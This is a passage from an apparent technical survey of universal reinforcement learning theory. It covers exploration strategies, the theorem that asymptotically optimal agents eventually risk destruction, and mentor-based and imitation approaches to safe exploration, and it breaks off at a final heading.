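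The position of the current hypothesis on the list can only move forward, and it cannot pass the true environment, so the policy eventually settles on one hypothesis. Suppose that acting on this hypothesis kept causing large losses for a lasting share of the time. Then bursts would begin at such moments again and again. In one of them the random actions would happen to match the truly best policy for long enough to expose the error. The bursts themselves cost little, since they take up only about 100 of the first million steps. (With some technical effort, one can replace the random numbers by a fixed sequence and make the policy deterministic.)

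This policy is incomputable, and Lattimore and Hutter show that every deterministic policy with this property must be. If such a policy were computable, so would be an environment that runs it and gives a reward of 0 for the action it chooses and 1 for any other. The policy would then receive 0 forever, and its gap would always be 1. They do not find this very worrying, because that environment is about as complex as the policy, the real world is not generally designed to defeat one particular agent, and a computable agent with access to random numbers can be weakly optimal in large but more manageable classes of environments.

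If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. At age t, the agent's next t steps carry half of all the remaining weight. To find out whether a long run of "down" unlocks a reward, the agent may have to spend steps 1,000 to 2,000 on the test, and later steps 10,000 to 20,000. Repeating such tests forever keeps the average gap from converging to zero, but giving them up means missing the reward if there is one. A growing horizon made self-optimising policies possible in ergodic Markov decision processes, but in general environments, a horizon that grows in proportion to age makes thorough exploration sacrifice too much reward.

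### Why occasional random actions are not enough

The usual remedy in simpler settings is to take a random action occasionally, with a probability that shrinks over time. This works in a finite Markov decision process because the agent keeps returning to the same states. It fails in general environments for at least two reasons.

One is that discoveries may require several unusual actions in a row. Take an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t and faces the environment in which three downs unlock the reward. The expected number of times that it explores on three consecutive steps after step 100 is

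Σ 1/(t(t+1)(t+2)) = 1/(2 × 100 × 101), summed from t = 100

or about 1 in 20,000. It will almost certainly never find the reward, and its gap will never close. This is why Lattimore and Hutter's policy explores in bursts.

The other reason is that opportunities may be rare. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a feature of the environment that is visible only at exponentially spaced times. If it appears at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the same agent explores at those steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, and has a 29% chance of never exploring at any of them. A probability that shrinks more slowly solves this case but fails in an environment where opportunities are rarer still. The rate of exploration has to depend on what the agent has yet to learn instead of on the time step.

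### Thompson sampling

In posterior sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it. The method is also called Thompson sampling, after Thompson, who proposed it for bandits in 1933. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent keeps each hypothesis for one effective horizon before drawing again. The share of the discounted future beyond this horizon shrinks towards zero as the agent ages. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent becomes optimal in mean in any countable class of environments that contains the true one, whatever the discount function.

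The proof relies on the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour becoming accurate. A Thompson sampler's behaviour includes the best policy for each hypothesis that keeps a lasting share of the posterior. If a hypothesis's share never falls below 0.1, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least 0.01, and two draws are enough to cover a full horizon from any starting point. The agent's error about the results of that hypothesis's best policy is then at most 100 times its error about the results of its own behaviour, so it also goes to zero.

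Now suppose the agent draws hypothesis ρ. With high probability, the predictions of ρ are nearly right both for the policy that is best under ρ and for the policy that is best in the true environment. Under ρ, the first policy is at least as good as the second, so it must be nearly as good in the true environment.

A Thompson sampler does not give up in the example where the Bayes-optimal agent did. After the failure at step 100, each draw has a 1/103 chance of picking a hypothesis under which the risky action eventually gives a reward. The sampler keeps trying the action, at longer and longer intervals, and finds the reward no matter how late it becomes available.

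Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits itself for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where the agent can earn 1/2 per step at home or make a two-step excursion, which leads to something better only if a path has opened. The agent has to check infinitely often. If the path is closed, the best thing to do after the first step is to turn back, but the hypothesis that the agent has drawn tells it to go on. At that moment its gap is at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and this happens infinitely often. They leave open whether the agent is weakly optimal. (Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it weakly optimal in their papers, citing the same result.)

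An agent that eventually becomes optimal can also lose a lot of reward along the way. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, and exactly one of n other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, an agent that always pulls the known arm loses 1 unit of reward in 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about half of the other arms before it finds the good one and loses about 500 units.

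### When does optimality bring low regret?

An asymptotically optimal agent has low regret in an environment where early mistakes do not matter in the long run, which Leike and colleagues call recoverable. More exactly, if one agent follows the best policy up to step t and another follows any other policy, the largest possible difference between the best values they can expect to attain from then on must go to zero as t grows. An environment with a lasting trap, such as the two doors, is not recoverable.

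Their theorem states that, in a recoverable environment, every policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided the discount weights are all positive, never increase, and give an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Regret here is the total undiscounted reward lost over the first m steps, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions.

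Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose a mistake leaves the agent without reward for ten steps before it is back where it was. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, this removes about 65% of the attainable value at any age, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 940 steps at age 10,000 and about 9,200 at age one million, so a ten-step delay becomes negligible as the agent ages. If the horizon grows without limit, every environment with finitely many hidden states is recoverable as long as some policy leads from each state to every other.

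Without recoverability, even the best discounted policy for a fully known environment can have linear regret. The policy may accept a small permanent loss later in exchange for reward now, and because regret is undiscounted, that loss adds to it at every later step.

The earlier paper *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies traps as the main obstacle to learning in countable classes. It defines "value-stable" environments, in which an agent can recover from mistakes, and shows that they include some that no finite-state model can represent.

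### Exploring for information

Thompson sampling investigates only what would be worth doing under some hypothesis, whereas other agents seek information directly. Lattimore's BayesExp normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Whenever it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount within its effective horizon, it instead follows the policy with the highest expected information gain for that horizon. The threshold falls slowly towards zero.

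If the prior has finite entropy, these phases become rare because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Entropy measures the agent's total uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and under its own beliefs the agent cannot expect to gain more information than that. With an entropy of 20 bits, for example, it can expect at most 200 phases with an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more each. Between phases, little remains for it to learn from any course of action, so its plans are nearly right. BayesExp is weakly optimal in countable classes of both random and deterministic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age (a theorem in Leike's thesis). It is not strongly optimal because it commits itself to long explorations, much as Thompson sampling does.

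Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, avoid the lock-in. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), considers an "expedition" of every length m, which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It also considers expeditions that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago and would now be in the middle of. At each step it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

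min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain of the expedition }

where η is a constant, and it takes the Bayes-optimal action with the remaining probability. The cap is 1/2 for the one-step expedition, 1/12 for each two-step expedition and 1/36 for each three-step one, and all the caps together add up to 1.

To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it three separate times, which happens with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. This is very inefficient, but it lets Inq turn back at every step. Once exploration has become improbable, Inq's value in the middle of an expedition therefore stays close to the value of its normal behaviour.

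Exploration does become improbable, again because the information is finite, but it does not stop too soon. If Inq could always expect at least a fixed amount of information from some expedition, it would keep a fixed chance of completing it, would complete it infinitely often, and would gain more than the finite information available, which is impossible. So the agent eventually knows the consequences of every course of action within any fixed number of steps. This holds even when opportunities to learn are rare. If a feature appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, Inq is as likely to explore it at step one million as at the beginning, provided the agent is still as uncertain about it.

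Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Besides realizability, the theorem requires that the effective horizon stay bounded, as it does under geometric discounting, and that the prior have finite entropy. They ensure finite entropy by making the prior's weights fall slightly faster with complexity than those in Solomonoff's prior.

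This is consistent with the 2011 theorem, because the theorem's proof covers only deterministic policies, although the paper's abstract states the result for all agents. A deterministic policy that explores less and less has a last step T at which it chooses "down" three times in a row, and an environment can start offering its reward just after T. A policy that randomises has no such step. For example, it can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that exploration becomes less and less likely but never ends. In 2016, Leike and colleagues still listed as open the question of whether a randomising policy can be strongly optimal, which the result for Inq later settled.

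### Optimistic agents

A much simpler method works for a finite class of environments. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) have the agent believe the most favorable hypothesis. If all the environments are deterministic, the agent picks the one with the highest attainable value among those that its history has not ruled out. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts that environment, and then picks again.

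Each contradiction removes at least one hypothesis, so a finite class allows only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the reward its hypothesis predicts. This is at least as much as any policy could get in the true environment, because the true environment was also among the candidates. The agent may believe something false forever, but it acts optimally. The agent uses no prior, so it also tries actions that a Bayes-optimal agent would judge too unlikely to yield reward.

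This result comes with a finite bound, unlike the others. The gap exceeds ε at no more than

N · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

steps, where N is the number of environments. For ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 steps.

If the environments are random, an observation may make a hypothesis implausible without ruling it out. So the agent discards a hypothesis once the probability of the history under it falls below z times the probability under the best hypothesis. With N environments, the probability that the gap eventually falls below any given size and stays there is at least 1 − z(N − 1). For ten environments and z = 0.001, that is at least 99.1%, which leaves a risk of at most 0.9% that unlucky observations make the agent discard the true hypothesis.

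Sunehag and Hutter extend the method to certain infinite classes, but it fails for some countable ones. In the example with the risky action, suppose that ν∞ is true. At every step n, hypothesis νₙ is still consistent with the history and predicts an immediate reward of 1. The optimist takes the risky action, gets 0, moves on to νₙ₊₁, and never earns any reward.

### An agent without a model of its environment

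All these agents maintain hypotheses about how the environment works. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead "model-free", meaning that it learns how much reward follows each action without representing why. Kim and Lee prove an optimality result for a model-free agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction).

AIQI uses Bayesian prediction to estimate its own returns, without simulating the environment or planning ahead. A return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. For each action, the agent predicts the return it would get if it took that action now and then followed its usual policy. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and with probability τ it takes a random action.

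The agent finds out the return from an action only H steps later, so it cannot use the latest returns for its next prediction. Kim and Lee therefore run N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, so the return from its last turn is known by its next turn.

Their theorem gives strong asymptotic ε-optimality, meaning that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays at or below about ε, for any ε the designer chooses in advance. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the values τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104 satisfy the theorem's conditions. The agent then acts at random once in 1,000 steps, forever. Because τ does not shrink, the agent eventually finds rare opportunities and tries long sequences of unusual actions, but the gap need not go to zero.

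The main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's class of predictors must include the correct one. Which predictor is correct depends on the agent's future behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictors. An ordinary list of computable predictors does not guarantee that the condition holds. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. So although AIQI needs no model of the environment, it is no more practical than AIXI in its general form.

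AIQI also depends on having produced its own data. If it learns from a history that another policy generated, it predicts that policy's returns. It then chooses the action that would be best if the other policy took over immediately afterwards, which may be a poor choice if AIQI keeps acting. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fail in this way in classes where AIXI would succeed.

The same proof technique repairs a result about Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that learns models of its environment and its own behaviour. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on assumptions that nobody had justified. Kim and Lee add a constant rate of random exploration and prove ε-optimality without those assumptions, provided that the agent's class of environments contains the true one and its class of policies contains its own.

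## Why does exploring enough to become optimal lead to destruction?

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq discover rare opportunities because they never completely stop experimenting, but in a dangerous environment this can destroy them. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) credits Leike with the observation that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps cannot be asymptotically optimal unless it explores boldly enough to fall into them eventually. Cohen and colleagues later made this precise by proving that, under one assumption about the environment, every strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated" (their term) with probability 1.

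### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any event, meaning any property of the agent's whole infinite history, such as "from some step onwards, every reward is 0". With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some type of situation recurs forever and following some plan from there for a fixed number of steps causes the event with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. A program must be able to recognise the situation from the history and compute the plan. For a robot that keeps passing a cliff, the situation is "at the edge" and the plan is "drive forward". If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

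The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which says that in the true environment, the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The agent can still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 on nine of every ten steps and 0 on the tenth never has a value above about 0.94.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

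Suppose a robot keeps passing a ledge, and its value in the true environment never exceeds 0.6. It has driven off the ledge three times, survived, and never does so again. A second environment is identical to the true one until the fourth drop, then gives a reward of 1 at every step. A program can simulate the true environment and count the drops, so the second environment is computable.

The robot never makes the fourth drop, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one, driving off the ledge is worth 1 every time the robot stands there, while the robot's own policy is worth at most 0.6. This gap of at least 0.4 recurs forever, so the robot is not strongly optimal in the second environment. The same argument works for any number of drops. A strongly optimal robot that keeps returning to the ledge must therefore drive off it infinitely often, though it can do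 so more and more rarely.

The argument extends to plans of any length, one step at a time. Suppose the plan is to drive off the ledge and then into the river below. We already know that the robot takes the first step infinitely often. If it completed the plan only three times, it would stop one step short infinitely often. In an environment where the fourth completion brings a reward of 1 forever, the missing step is worth 1 each time, so the robot would fall short of optimal every time it declined that step.

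By the Try Everything Lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that recurs forever. This holds even if the robot considers a paradise beneath the ledge extremely improbable, because strong asymptotic optimality requires it to become optimal in every computable environment, including those with a tiny prior weight.

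### From repeated trials to ruin

Suppose each drop from the ledge has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot. Its chance of surviving 500 drops is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. Attempts at a longer plan may overlap, so the proof uses only attempts that don't, and there are still infinitely many of those. If each has at least an ε chance of causing destruction, the chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

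For weakly optimal agents, the theorem is slightly weaker. Either the event happens or it stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means that the opportunity recurs in a lasting positive share of all steps. A ledge that the robot passes every hundred steps is regularly accessible, but a weakly optimal robot can forever avoid one that appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because its share of all steps shrinks toward zero.

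The printed proof of the weak version has a gap for plans of more than one step. It shows that the agent cannot be one step short of paradise for a lasting share of the time, but then assumes that the agent can be in that position only finitely often, which does not follow. For short plans, we can repair the proof by measuring the loss at the start of the plan. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step plan that ends in permanent rewards of 1 is worth at least 0.99^49, or about 0.61, which is more than the robot's 0.6. The repair fails if the plan is much longer than the effective horizon, because the reward then comes too late to make refusing the plan a mistake.

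### What do "destroyed" and "incapacitated" mean?

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined. We could call an agent destroyed when all its future rewards are 0, as in the death state of Martin and colleagues, or when its actions no longer affect what it perceives. But if the agent has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine, we might not consider it destroyed even when the original receives only blank observations. For sceptics, Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on the reader's own judgement. Destruction would then be the set of histories for which a complete model of the reader's brain, asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would answer "yes" with probability above 0.9. The theorem holds for any of these definitions.

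"Incapacitated" is a more questionable label. The paper applies it to any agent that can no longer reach destruction, arguing that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing them implies a great loss of ability. Even a pen gives a person such means. The paper concedes that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had them.

The second outcome can occur even when destruction is physically possible. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described this outcome more strictly, as one where the agent's destruction is physically impossible. He considered that unlikely and so expected destruction. Suppose engineers keep adding padding below the ledge, so that the nth drop wrecks the robot with probability 1/(n+1)². The risk is 25% for the first drop and 11%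 for the second. Every drop carries some risk, but the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction at the ledge counts as inaccessible. The probability of surviving every drop is exactly 1/2, so if the robot faces no other danger, it has an even chance of exploring forever with all its abilities intact.

### Does the theorem matter for a finite life?

The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction can take. Suppose the robot is at the ledge on every step and drives off with probability 1/t at step t, and each drop again has a 1% chance of wrecking it. Over a million steps, it would make about 14 drops if it survived, and its chance of being wrecked would be about 13%. It would need about 10^217 steps to average 500 drops, assuming it survived.

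Asymptotic optimality does not constrain behavior over any finite period. A robot could avoid every ledge for its first million steps, then start running Inq from scratch, and still be strongly optimal. If we scrap the robot after those million steps, the theorem implies nothing about its risk, but the guarantee of eventual optimality is also worthless.

But the known agents do not wait. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a 10 by 10 grid world where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, even though their prior gave each cell a 25% chance of being a trap. The agents planned only six steps ahead in one type of small world, so we cannot infer from this test how quickly such agents come to harm elsewhere.

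For a finite life, the important quantity is the total risk. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Even an average risk that shrinks to zero does not ensure survival. For the robot that drives off with probability 1/t, the average risk per step goes to zero, but so does the total chance of survival.

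Even an agent that seeks only information has a reason to be careful. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) considers a maze with trapping states. An agent that explores every part of it will eventually get trapped, which ends its exploration and probably leaves its knowledge of the maze incomplete. According to the paper, optimal exploration over a fixed number of steps requires a policy that changes over time. For example, a risky passage is less of a problem near the end, when the agent has little exploration left to lose.

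### What if the agent is already in heaven?

The proof fails without the No Heaven assumption. If the robot already earns a reward of 1 at every step by staying at home, a promised reward of 1 at the ledge is no improvement, and an optimal agent could stop exploring. Designers could arrange this by giving an agent near-maximal rewards forever and building it to recognise this. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze the agent's policy.

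They also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is available. Inq, for example, explores to gain information, so high rewards do not make it stop. Without the assumption, a safer optimal agent may therefore be possible in a very generous environment, but none of these three would be safer there.

### Are the agents at fault, or the standard?

Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that contain them. Cohen and colleagues consider their theorem more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. The theorem applies to every asymptotically optimal agent, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the result.

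The standard itself therefore seems more likely to be at fault. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) classifies asymptotic optimality as measuring performance relative to the agent's earlier errors, which is why an agent stuck in hell still counts as successful. An agent that stays at the edge and never finds out what lies below may count as a failure, because the standard penalises missed opportunities but not the ruin that comes from investigating them.

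It also requires success in every computable environment, including one where dropping from a ledge for the thousandth time leads to paradise. One participant in the online discussion objected that real agents know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, replied that we are only "pretty sure" of that, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to give up knowledge or to risk destroying ourselves. This is a reasonable general warning, but in giving it Cohen concedes that the theorem's proof relies on environments few people would take seriously. If we could exclude them, an agent might be able to stop after finitely many trials, as optimistic agents do in a finite class of environments.

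Cohen and colleagues see the generality of their result as a strength. If it held only for finite-state environments, one could hope that the problem would disappear as AI improved, as car crashes might with better self-driving systems. They also warn against simply assuming that the environment is ergodic. An algorithm that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise often fails only slightly, but one that wrongly assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically.

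A Bayes-optimal agent can refuse the drop because it weighs paradise by its probability. If ordinary life is worth 0.6, a drop has a 1% chance of ending it, and w is the agent's belief that the next drop leads to paradise, then the drop is worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.99 × 0.6

This exceeds 0.6 only if w is above about 1.5%. If the agent's belief is lower and it has nothing else to learn from the drop, it stays on the ledge. Cohen and colleagues find such refusals reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be constantly missing a great opportunity.

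Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, asked in the discussion why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that its prior does not guarantee the right balance. In the example, a robot whose prior gives paradise a 2% chance goes over the edge.

A two-armed bandit experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) supports Cohen's caution. Bayesian agents whose prior badly underestimated the danger repeatedly pulled a high-reward arm that concealed a trap, and had high rates of catastrophe.

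Shah still thought some safe exploration was possible. An agent with a good model of the world can look for things it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm, as a person does when trying an unfamiliar food. But the agent has to learn a trustworthy model first. Another participant asked for a guarantee that was weaker than asymptotic optimality but still useful, and that didn't simply amount to maximising expected utility. Cohen's only suggestion was to require that the agent eventually do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

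## Can a mentor replace dangerous exploration?

Cohen's suggestion is based on an agent called Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues define in the paper that proves the destruction theorem. Mentee never explores by itself. When it has something to learn, it may let a mentor, an outside policy, act in its place for the next action. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. The mentor could be a person or an existing program. It doesn't have to be good at earning reward, but we must be able to trust it not to cause the harm we are worried about. An agent that flies a plane, for example, needs a pilot as its mentor.

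A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. They doubt that a mentor can do so in complex environments, where it may never take a certain dangerous series of actions only because the series is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if the agent proposed it.

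### When does Mentee defer?

Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. It considers every computable hypothesis about the environment and a countable class of hypotheses about the mentor, which must contain the mentor's real policy. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every percept, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor chooses the action.

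From these beliefs, Mentee calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for m steps. Let G(m, k) be the number of bits it expected to gain, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring that began at that point. The probability of deferring at the current step is

Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min{1, η · G(m, k) / m}, summed over m = 1, 2, 3, … and k = 0, …, m − 1

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights add up to 1, as they do for Inq, so the result is a probability. Including periods that could have begun a few steps ago gives Mentee a chance of completing long ones. Inq, however, explores with whichever plan it expects to be most informative, while Mentee can learn only from what the mentor happens to do.

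Mentee's deferral fades, as Inq's exploration does, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. Suppose the entropy of Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor is 20 bits, η = 0.1, and the expected information gain from two steps of mentoring is always 2 bits. The two-step term in the sum is then 1/12 × 0.1, or about 0.0083, and Mentee has at least a 0.0083² chance of deferring twice in a row. Each such opportunity has an expected gain of at least 0.00014 bits, so there can be at most about 144,000 of them that don't overlap. The conclusion holds in the real world as well as under Mentee's beliefs because the true environment and the true mentor policy have a fixed positive prior weight.

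Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for agents whose effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting:

- With probability 1, the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
- With probability 1, the shortfall of Mentee's value below the mentor's, if there is any, also goes to zero.

Either result would be trivial alone, because an agent could match the mentor by always deferring or do without the mentor by never deferring. The second theorem holds because Mentee can eventually predict the outcomes of both policies accurately. When it has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what would happen if it followed the mentor, and by merging of opinions it can also predict the outcome of its own policy. It picks the policy with the highest value in the mixture, so it would detect if the mentor's policy were better. It may also outperform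 the mentor, which an imitator cannot be expected to do.

### The actions Mentee takes by itself

The guarantee of safe exploration does not cover the steps on which Mentee acts without the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could generalise badly on one of these steps and destroy itself.

The footbridge shows how easily this can happen. The robot with γ = 0.9 believed that the bridge was sound with probability 0.8, and its Bayes-optimal action was to cross without tapping the planks. Suppose we turn it into a Mentee with η = 0.1 that already knows how its mentor behaves. Its uncertainty about the bridge is only 0.72 bits, so the probability of deferring on the first step is below 5%. The robot therefore crosses immediately with a probability above 95%, and by its own beliefs it has at least a 19% chance of ending up in the river. Having a careful mentor available hardly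 changes the risk, because Mentee's probability of deferring depends on how much it expects to learn, not on how much is at stake.

The theorem about value doesn't exclude this outcome either. Like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only the reward that can still be earned, and the mentor could earn none starting from the river.

### The gridworld test

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in the same kind of 10 by 10 grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had fallen into traps (present in each cell with probability 0.2, and paying −30 forever). Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee considered 15^100 possible mentor policies, one for every way of choosing a set of permitted directions in each of the 100 cells. (It could handle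 this number because it treated the cells separately.)

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than each of the other three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5% of steps. It might have earned more if the probability of deferring had fallen faster and the approximate planner had returned it to a dispenser sooner after the mentor led it away.

The comparison favours Mentee, since its mentor knew the position of every trap and the other agents had no such help. The test also barely examined the gap in the guarantee. Mentee's prior gave every cell a 25% chance of being a trap, so entering an unknown cell had an expected loss of 7.5 per step, while a dispenser yielded at most 0.75. With this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent has little reason to enter unknown cells unaided. A prior that underestimated the risk of traps would have made the test harder. So would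 a comparison with a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might also have avoided the traps but found fewer dispensers.

### Imitating the mentor

The gap closes if the agent stops pursuing reward and tries only to act as the mentor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) aims for events to unfold much as they would have if the mentor had acted throughout. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. In this paper the environment never restarts, and both the environment and the mentor may be random and depend on the entire history. The main assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable class known to the imitator.

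The imitator updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy whenever the mentor acts. At each step it ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight and identifies the plausible ones. A policy is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all the policies ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to choose. Cohen and colleagues adapted this use of the minimum from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic reinforcement learner.

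Suppose there are three candidate policies for a robot at the footbridge:

| Candidate policy | Posterior weight | Walk left | Walk right | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.05, policy C is too improbable to be in the plausible set. The imitator walks left with probability 0.6, walks right with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.001, policy C is included, and the imitator asks with probability 0.7. In both cases it never crosses on its own initiative, because under at least one plausible policy the mentor has zero probability of crossing.

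A smaller α therefore leads to more questions, but it also makes the mentor's true policy more likely to remain plausible. If that policy has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it is in the plausible set at every step. This follows from Ville's inequality, because a policy whose posterior weight never falls below α is always plausible.

Meanwhile the questions become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

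E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), summed over all steps

The sum of the cubes is finite, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind, yet it would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The bound is also extremely loose. Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The employee's choices are slightly random, and a client quits when the recommendations no longer look like the employee's. With 531,441 candidate policies and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the theorem's bound for this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible policies assigned one recommendation probabilities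 from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator made it unaided with probability 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs.

### Mistakes the mentor almost never makes

A real mentor has some small chance of a fatal slip, and the imitator might make the same mistake more often. For a single action, this increase is bounded while the mentor's true policy is plausible. If the mentor takes the action with probability p, the imitator chooses it on its own with probability at most p. The imitator asks the mentor with probability θ, and the mentor then takes the action with probability p. The total is at most (1 + θ)p, which is at most 2p. For example, if policy A in the table is the truth and α = 0.05, the robot walks right with probability 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, compared with the mentor's 0.2.

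Kosoy's agents also ask an advisor for help. When she and Cohen compared the two methods online, Cohen asked what happens under Kosoy's method if the advisor enters a trap with probability one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that the theorem then puts no limit on the probability that the agent enters the trap, because it assumes that the advisor never takes an unsafe action. She thought it straightforward to allow for rare slips, as long as they are much less likely than the advisor taking an optimal action.

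Cohen was concerned that programmers don't know these probabilities, whereas they need only a guess about the prior weight of the true mentor to set α. Kosoy thinks the two methods need different assumptions because they have different aims. An imitator only has to reproduce what the advisor does, but her agents are supposed to become nearly optimal even though the advisor isn't.

For events that depend on many steps, the imitator's guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the mentor chooses between two actions with a fair coin, and the imitator's questions leave it choosing one of them with probability 0.7. The mentor would choose that action 50 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If the imitator learned nothing along the way, its probability would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 20 million times higher. In practice it does learn from its questions, and Cohen and colleagues use this to prove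 that an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the mentor. (The proof requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action.)

But the imitator's probability may shrink far more slowly than the mentor's. For two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives a guarantee only if the event's probability under the mentor is below roughly 10^(−346,000). The theorem shows that such a guarantee exists, but its bounds are too weak for any designer to use.

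### How many questions might it take?

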